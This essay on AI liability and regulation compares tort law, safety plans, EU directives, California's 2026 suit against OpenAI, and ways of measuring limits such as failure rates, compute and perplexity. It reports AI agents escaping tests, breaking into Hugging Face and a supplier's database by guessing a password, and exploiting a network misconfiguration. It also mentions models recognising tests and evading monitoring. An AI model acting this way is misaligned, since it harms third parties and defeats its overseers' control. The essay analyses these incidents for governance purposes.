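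In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes instead that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of harm too large to pay for or insure. The firm in the example could not pay $90 billion of the $100 billion, and a 1% chance of that shortfall is an expected loss of $900 million. If the same carelessness had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $9 billion for that accident would make the firm bear that $900 million in advance. A precaution that halved both chances would then be well worth buying for the firm.

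Current law would not allow anything like this. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that awards should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. At that ratio, punitive damages for a $400,000 clean-up would be $3.6 million.

A prior limit requires the precaution before anything goes wrong, so the firm must spend $200 million whether it is worth $10 billion or $10 million, provided that the authority can detect a violation and punish it heavily enough. Skipping the precaution would save the firm $200 million and add $50 million to its expected liability, for a net gain of $150 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would not outweigh that gain, but an order to stop running the model might.

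| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the $10 billion firm | Does the firm spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million | No |
| Negligence, judged correctly | $100 million | No |
| Strict liability with $16 billion of compulsory insurance | $130 million | No |
| Strict liability with $100 billion of compulsory insurance | $500 million | Yes, if the insurer can check |
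| Strict liability with a prior limit | $50 million, plus the expected penalty | Yes, if the expected penalty is above $150 million |

But to set a limit, officials have to know the figures. If the precaution reduced the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent $100 million of expected harm, and requiring it would cost $100 million more than that. Liability is therefore more useful for the many harms that a developer can afford to pay for and understands better than officials do, while limits and insurance are more useful for the few that could bankrupt it.

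### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Some people who distrust a central regulator would reduce liability to get developers to accept outside oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over injuries and losses caused by customers' misuse of their models. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply.

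Several private bodies would compete with different standards and methods, under government oversight intended to keep them from competing on leniency. They would examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. Ball prefers this to rules for individual models because developers change their models almost weekly. Certifying the company could also cover internal tests like OpenAI's, which checks on released models would miss.

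The trade has some appeal for both developers and the public. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer may have done everything a sensible company would do and still face a jury that knows what harm followed. With a certificate, the developer would know in advance how much care is enough. The public would get outside checks on companies that might otherwise refuse them.

Firms won't join a voluntary scheme, however, if meeting its requirements costs more than its protection is worth. In the earlier example, the firm's expected liability is at most $100 million, so it would risk lawsuits rather than spend $200 million on the precaution to get a certificate, even if every claim it faced involved misuse. The certifier could attract the firm by dropping the requirement, but the public would then lose the right to sue and get no extra safety in return.

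ARI rejects the trade because it holds that no examination should create immunity. Shavell's argument supports this, since a firm that is immune once it passes has little reason to fix a danger the examiners overlooked. Without immunity, a careful developer can still show its certificate to the court as evidence, and the injured party can try to prove that the certifier missed something.

Ball's safe harbor covers only misuse by customers, so it is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. No customer told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could still have brought a claim against OpenAI even if OpenAI had been certified. The case of the retailer's agent is similar, but it would be harder to classify if the retailer had told the agent to get the supplier's prices by any means necessary, because the developer could then argue that the retailer had misused the agent.

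### Liability for what a model does on its own

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for this kind of conduct. Hashim and colleagues describe its terms as ambitious because they cover unintended actions that models take against third parties. Developers normally offer lack of intent as an excuse, but under this rule it would help to establish the claim. Hugging Face and the supplier are both third parties, with no contract that might limit what they could recover.

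A claim of this type would not depend on a promise in the developer's safety plan or on the harm reaching SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The draft's supporters and Ball also disagree less than they may seem to, since he would protect developers from claims over customers' misuse and the draft addresses actions that nobody intended. They would still have to decide who pays when a customer's careless instruction leads an agent to do something the customer didn't want.

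Representative Lori Trahan has a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This addresses Shavell's worry that injurers will escape lawsuits, but it does nothing about developers that can't afford to pay damages.

The Senate's September draft used a term from negligence law, "duty of care", for something closer to regulation. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, as Stan reports. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The secretary could ask before any harm occurred, whereas a victim can sue only after an injury. But the duty would do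 little in practice if the secretary never asked.

### Europe's two liability directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims with negligence claims. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence about those systems. Once a victim had shown that a defendant was at fault, courts could in some cases also have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output, leaving the defendant to disprove the link. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

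The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems. The manufacturer is strictly liable, so a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is probably right.

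A safety plan would help a developer here mainly by preventing defects. If the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, the court would presume a defect, but meeting the requirements would not generally protect the developer from a claim. A manufacturer can sometimes escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. That defense may matter a great deal for models whose behavior surprises their developers, though member states can choose to exclude it.

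The directive leaves large gaps for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to their property, or loss of data they don't use professionally. A patient injured because an AI product corrupted her hospital's records could sue the product's manufacturer. Hugging Face and the supplier could not claim under the directive because they are companies. An unreleased model that escapes from a test may also fall outside the directive, since the developer has not put it on the market.

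The 2026 incidents have revived the argument over a separate liability law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the debate now includes who should pay when systems cause harm during testing, before they go on sale. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree about bringing liability rules back. A Green member of the European Parliament argued for them, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

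### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river.

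The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems, and that the company told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

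The unfair competition claim relies partly on what OpenAI told people about its precautions. According to the state, the company assured customers and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 has a good-faith exemption, but the Unfair Competition Law generally requires only that a statement was likely to deceive people, so an honest mistake may still violate it.

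Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to remove the danger and stop the unlawful conduct. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state is also seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only penalties and court orders. Penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own case to recover its losses. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the maximum would be $200,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer.

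OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned model activity, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem found by every major AI lab (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state disputes OpenAI's account of its cooperation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

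Anthropic and Meta reported similar failures, so OpenAI has a point about being singled out. But careless testing wouldn't be reasonable even if the whole industry did it, as the 1932 ruling against the tug owner showed. Four nonprofit groups have also sued a wider set of companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. Private groups face an extra hurdle because California lets them sue under this law only if they have lost money or property as a result of the conduct.

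Bonta wrote about the state's case in his newsletter on November 22, saying that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer may not be due until mid-December or later.

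### General law as a gap filler

In the emergency office's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The Attorney General could still sue over it, because neither general law requires catastrophic harm or a broken promise in a safety plan. The general laws also offer a stronger remedy than SB 53's penalty, because a court could order OpenAI not to test hacking agents without a secure network and constant monitoring, and punish it for disobeying. That order would be an operating limit, but it would apply to only one company and come at least four months after the attack it might have prevented.

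General law gives developers much less warning of what they must do. OpenAI could read SB 53 and see which incidents it had to report, but no statute specifies how many safeguards a hacking test needs to avoid being a legal nuisance. A judge will have to decide that with the same limited expertise that leads some people to distrust regulators. Litigation does at least let the state force OpenAI to hand over documents, which the state's emergency office cannot do.

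Florida is using general law against a product already on sale. In June 2026, the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harms from ChatGPT, including addiction among children. The suit includes claims of unfair practices, public nuisance, negligence and strict liability, and it seeks damages as well as penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

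Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to California cities and counties over lead paint in homes, 19 years after the case began. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. That reasoning threatens Florida's nuisance claim more than California's, which concerns agents that got out of a test and broke into other people's computers.

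## Whether a safe limit can be written and measured

A nuclear operator can check a reactor against its safety limit by reading a pressure gauge. An operating limit for AI also needs a definite condition and a way to tell whether a model or company meets it. Many supporters of plan-based rules doubt that officials can supply either yet, which is a large part of why they favor letting developers write the precautions.

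### An acceptable failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a numerical limit on how often a system may fail. They criticize the EU's AI Act and similar rules for requiring high-risk systems to be safe without stating such a limit. Under their scheme, an authority first announces the highest failure probability it will accept, δ, and the range of conditions under which the system must meet it. The developer then samples the system's behavior under those conditions and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

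The authority, rather than the developer, decides how much risk is acceptable. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents society will tolerate in order to travel but doesn't guarantee a safe journey. Testers don't need to see inside the system. A second tester can repeat the test and expose a false certificate, and the developer must repeat the test after every material update.

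The calculation relies on an existing method, RoMA. A tester takes a picture that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can estimate how often the system would misclassify such copies, even if it misclassified none in the sample. A companion tool averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin for error.

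Levy and Perl use a car's automatic emergency brake as their example. They divide its possible failures into those caused by glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Their case study describes the procedure but includes no measurements, and they leave the trial on a real system to future work. The evidence for RoMA comes from earlier experiments. On aviation networks with only 300 neurons, for instance, its estimates came within 1% of the exact answers.

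The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, unfair decisions or inputs outside the agreed range. The method is also poorly suited to language models. When researchers changed single letters in sentences to imitate typing errors, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

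### How many trials a low failure rate requires

Suppose an agent has a probability δ of breaking into a computer on any one task. It completes one task without a break-in with probability 1 − δ, and n independent tasks with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate above δ at 95% confidence, testers need so many clean trials that an agent this bad would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

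(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ). When δ is small, ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n must be at least about 3/δ. The table includes the cost at $5 of computing per trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost at $5 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About $15,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About $15 million |
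| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About $15 billion |

As a rule of thumb, testers need three times as many clean trials as the number of uses in which society would accept one failure. Showing that break-ins happen no more than once in a million tasks therefore takes three million clean trials, which a large developer could run before an important release. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how much people use the agent. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, one in a million means ten break-ins a day. To show that a disaster would happen no more than once in ten years, testers would have to simulate thirty years of use without one.

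If an agent fails once during testing, the number of trials needed to show that it meets a one-in-a-thousand limit rises from 2,995 to about 4,700. An authority would also need to know about every attempt, because a developer who keeps retesting may eventually pass by luck. If a developer tests 20 versions of an agent that each fail once in a thousand tasks, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes.

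Levy and Perl's own scheme needs far more trials because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the margin of error that they admit is very conservative. They aim to rule out a failure rate δ of one in a billion at 99% confidence and note that the formula gives the sample size, but they don't calculate it. Even if the system never fails in the test, the formula requires ln(100)/(2δ²) pictures, or about 2.3 billion billion, which would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. Counting clean trials, as in the table, would require only ln(100)/δ pictures, or about 4.6 billion, and take less than 80 minutes at the same speed.

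RoMA uses a bell curve to estimate rare failures from a small sample, so the estimate is accurate only if the curve describes those rare failures correctly. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average. A sample of a few thousand contains nothing that far out, so testers can't check whether the curve is accurate there.

### Trials that don't match real use

The formula assumes independent trials, but trials of AI agents often aren't independent. Suppose testers build 100 imitation supplier websites and give the agent 30 differently worded tasks on each, for a total of 3,000 trials. If the agent's behavior depends only on the website, the extra wordings add no information, and the testers effectively have 100 trials. If the agent never fails, the test then rules out only failure rates above about 3%, rather than those above 0.1%.

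Independent trials don't show how often a model will fail against an attacker, who chooses the inputs most likely to make it fail. If one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a few thousand random wordings will almost certainly miss it. Someone who finds that wording can post it online, and the failure rate for everyone who uses it is 100%. Attackers may not need to search for long. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

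Ordinary customers can also take an agent outside the tested conditions. Suppose it never fails on the kinds of task in the test, but 1% of real tasks involve something the testers left out, such as a supplier's database protected by a common password. If the agent breaks into the database in half of those tasks, its real failure rate is 0.5%, five times the rate that 2,995 trials without a failure seemed to rule out.

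Engineers in aviation and nuclear power face a milder form of the same problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these engineers work from precise specifications, so they know what a component should do before they test it, and the component stays the same until somebody redesigns it. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. When a company builds a product on another developer's model, that developer may also change the model after the product is tested, and the certificate would then no longer describe the system in use.

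### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A product can meet a precise numerical limit in a test and exceed it in normal use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. American rules allowed the cars to emit up to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and laboratories checked this by running them through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

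Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen admitted the cheating to regulators in September 2015, after they threatened not to approve its next models.

The numerical limit was still useful, because without it the researchers would have found high emissions but no violation. American law also banned "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving, so regulators could punish the deception as well as the pollution. A law on AI could similarly forbid developers from training a model to recognize tests and behave better in them.

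That ban would not cover a model that learned, without anyone intending it, to tell tests from real use. Regulators would then have to measure the product in use, as the researchers in West Virginia did. This may not get easier, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Training compute and dangerous-capability thresholds

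Nobody can count disasters before they happen, so lawmakers use things they can measure and hope that danger rises with them. The simplest is training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts and a model can't change by behaving well in a test.

According to the research organization Epoch AI, the amount of computation used to train a model was a reasonable proxy for its capability when the EU drafted the AI Act. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, then took 90–99% of that computation, and more pretraining reliably produced a better model. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, such as training a model on another model's output or rewarding it for solving problems. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early on that laws built around pretraining might miss gains from letting models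 reason longer before they answer.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California, New York and Illinois use to define a frontier model. He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Because McCandlish said only "most", the largest Claude models may still exceed the threshold.

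Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. Lowering the threshold would help for a while. But if developers need a third as much computation each year for the same result, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Compute can still serve as a first filter if officials keep updating the threshold, but falling below it doesn't show that a model is safe.

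A dangerous-capability threshold is closer to the hazard. An authority might require extra safeguards for any model that can break into a realistic company network without help. A model that succeeds in a test has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have been given poor tools or too little time. Developers who want to avoid the safeguards have little reason to investigate why a model failed.

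A test also can't separate dangerous models from very dangerous ones once every new model gets nearly full marks, so officials then need a harder test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

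In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next. If it gave the n words that actually appeared the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the model gave the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A model choosing among four equally likely words each time would get the same score. A lower score means better prediction. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, and call it pretraining loss when they measure it after the first stage of training.

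Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on intelligence gained by learning to predict a huge body of text. If so, measuring how well a model predicts text measures the source of its other abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that pretraining loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

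Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity can reflect gains from better algorithms that a count of training operations would miss. For that reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it much better than compute alone, though possibly not the right metric for pacing.

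A limit that applies to all developers would first need a shared unit of measurement. The online notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* explain that models read text in pieces, and that a model's perplexity depends on how its developer divides the text. If two models assign the same probability to a page, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 200, the first might have a perplexity of 7.4 and the second only 2.7, although they predict the page equally well. Developers could fix this by using the same text and averaging over letters instead of pieces. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far measured loss on their own data in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the heights.

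Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most obvious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code or being helpful. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

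| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, and a safety limit needs an upper bound. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, supplied the capability scores, but the loss figures are OpenAI's own.

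Kaplan also objects that developers could respond to a limit by changing their training to produce a worse loss, at almost no cost and without making the model any weaker. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

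These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan wants to add three: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly than loss does, but they are harder to define and measure. For example, o3's capability score of 149 shows that it did better than GPT-4.5 on a set of benchmarks, but not that it is more likely to break into a supplier's database. METR tried to measure the effect on research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found informative because it could help competitors.

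### Defining AI that improves itself

Several proposals would ban or pause AI that improves itself, and the draft SAFE AI Act would allow bounds on how fast capabilities grow. Officials enforcing a ban would have to know what it covers. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), which is generally skeptical of new AI regulation, distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. Cases in between are hard to classify. A coding agent might speed up the software that trains the next model, or it might also run experiments and select the best results. A ban that covered both uses would outlaw much of what AI companies already do. If it covered only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by paying someone to approve the work without reviewing it.

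Lawmakers could instead cap the share of research that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. An imperfect published figure can be informative, but the choice of unit would matter much more for a cap. If AI writes 95 of every 100 lines of code while people choose every experiment, its share is 95% measured by lines of code but zero measured by decisions about experiments.

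A waiting period is much easier to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. An inspector could compare two dates in the company's records without having to define self-improvement. But the wait improves safety only if the developer learns something during it. Lorica doubts the value of proposals to release models publicly for three to nine months before using them internally, because ordinary customers' use may never reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems.

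### Limits on conduct

A waiting period is a limit on conduct, because it restricts what a company does rather than what its model can do. A ban on unauthorized access is also a limit on conduct. To apply it, an official needs evidence that an agent entered a computer without the owner's permission. Hugging Face could detect the break-in it suffered without knowing the attackers' perplexity or training compute.

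Some cases will still be disputed. The retailer's agent guessed a password, which is plainly unauthorized. If the supplier had instead posted its prices on an open web page whose terms of use forbade automated visitors, it would be less clear whether the agent's visit was unauthorized. American courts have disagreed about similar visits by ordinary software. But courts and regulators have long experience with arguments about permission and very little with arguments about capability scores.

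It is much harder to guarantee in advance that an agent will obey the limit. Amo Alonso and Pavone write in *Controllable AI* (2026) that engineers still have only a limited ability to guarantee how generative models behave. What counts as safe depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training procedure can list every combination beforehand. They suggest borrowing from control engineering, in which a separate controller monitors a machine as it runs and corrects it. An autopilot, for example, keeps a plane level without predicting every gust.

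A network block is a similar but cruder barrier. It works without anyone having to predict what an agent will try, and engineers can test it without understanding the model. It can also fail, as one did in September 2026, when an internal OpenAI model exploited a network configuration mistake to get limited internet access. But a faulty setting is easier to find and repair than a tendency to guess passwords. Lorica has doubts about broader restrictions but thinks concrete security requirements make sense here.

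A conduct limit can also work without a guarantee that it will never be broken. Police can fine drivers who speed without first certifying that they won't. Relying on penalties afterwards is acceptable for break-ins that cost a supplier $400,000, provided somebody notices them. It is not acceptable for a model that helps someone make a contagious virus, because a fine would not remedy an epidemic.

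For harms like that, officials have to act on a model's capability, even though they measure it badly. They can allow for poor measurements by imposing something less severe than a ban on models that test positive. If a crude test of biological knowledge decides only which models must run behind stronger barriers and tighter access controls, officials can set the threshold low. Some harmless models will be restricted unnecessarily, which will cost their developers money and inconvenience some biologists, but the developers can still sell the models.

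## Whether developers keep to their plans, and who checks

A clear plan or a measurable limit does little unless somebody can check whether the developer is keeping to it. Supporters of plan-based rules expect publicity, audits and the threat of a fine to make developers follow their plans. Critics expect developers to reinterpret or rewrite their plans once they become expensive to follow. The short record so far gives the critics some support, but it also includes a few cases in which outside scrutiny worked.

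### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating the law in releasing its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the plan requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

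OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, and it admitted that the plan's wording was "ambiguous". The company said that its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure it and was relying on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the plan and did not find it ambiguous.

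The dispute is about compliance with the plan rather than the quality of the safeguards. Even an inspector with access to all the company's files would have had to decide what the plan meant before settling it. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer can benefit from its own unclear drafting. A legislature could add such a rule, or require the safeguard whenever a developer can't measure the ability that is supposed to trigger it.

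California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, ten months after the allegation, no penalty over the release had become public, and the public still didn't know whether OpenAI had kept to its plan. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents.

### Changed commitments

A developer can avoid breaking its plan by amending it first. The advocacy group ARI says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that within two years all three leading developers retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside standard stopped them. The cases differ more than that summary suggests.

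Anthropic dropped a commitment in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not show that it had the risks under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Calvin criticized this change and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, such as its strict biological safeguards, and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53. These are good reasons to think Anthropic cares about safety, but they don't make its promises harder to change.

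Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", which he said contained nothing binding on the models the company uses internally. Amodei gave the same defense. If a company keeps its ambitious promises in one document and files another as its legal plan, the state can probably enforce only the second. An auditor could then find the company fully compliant even if it ignored the promises its customers had read.

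OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. It also removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks, saying it would address that risk through its usage rules and other policies.

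In March 2025, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental. It did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament later accused Google of breaking the voluntary Seoul commitments, and Google said it was honoring them.

The Google dispute was about whether Google kept a voluntary promise. The Anthropic and OpenAI changes concern whether the plans themselves are adequate, because each company could follow its new plan fully and still do less than it once promised. Not every change weakens a plan. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, which may be stricter than the old ones or simply clearer. A plan that could never change would also soon require obsolete tests. But OpenAI's clause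 makes its precautions depend partly on its least careful competitor, which is a good argument for a minimum that applies to every developer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in its risk report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

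This review judged adequacy, so Anthropic could have followed every step of its policy and received the same criticism. The low estimate relied on the model's limits, so it stops being reassuring when the company trains a better model. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

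METR worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication. It did neither, but readers had to rely on the company choosing not to use those rights. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR had more access for another review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This is closer to a finding about compliance, because a threshold in a plan determines which precautions the developer must take. In the assessment published alongside it, METR could state its main conclusions freely and say when Anthropic had redacted something important.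 METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which parts of the argument they must take on trust.

According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The access came from a promise Amodei made in September to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

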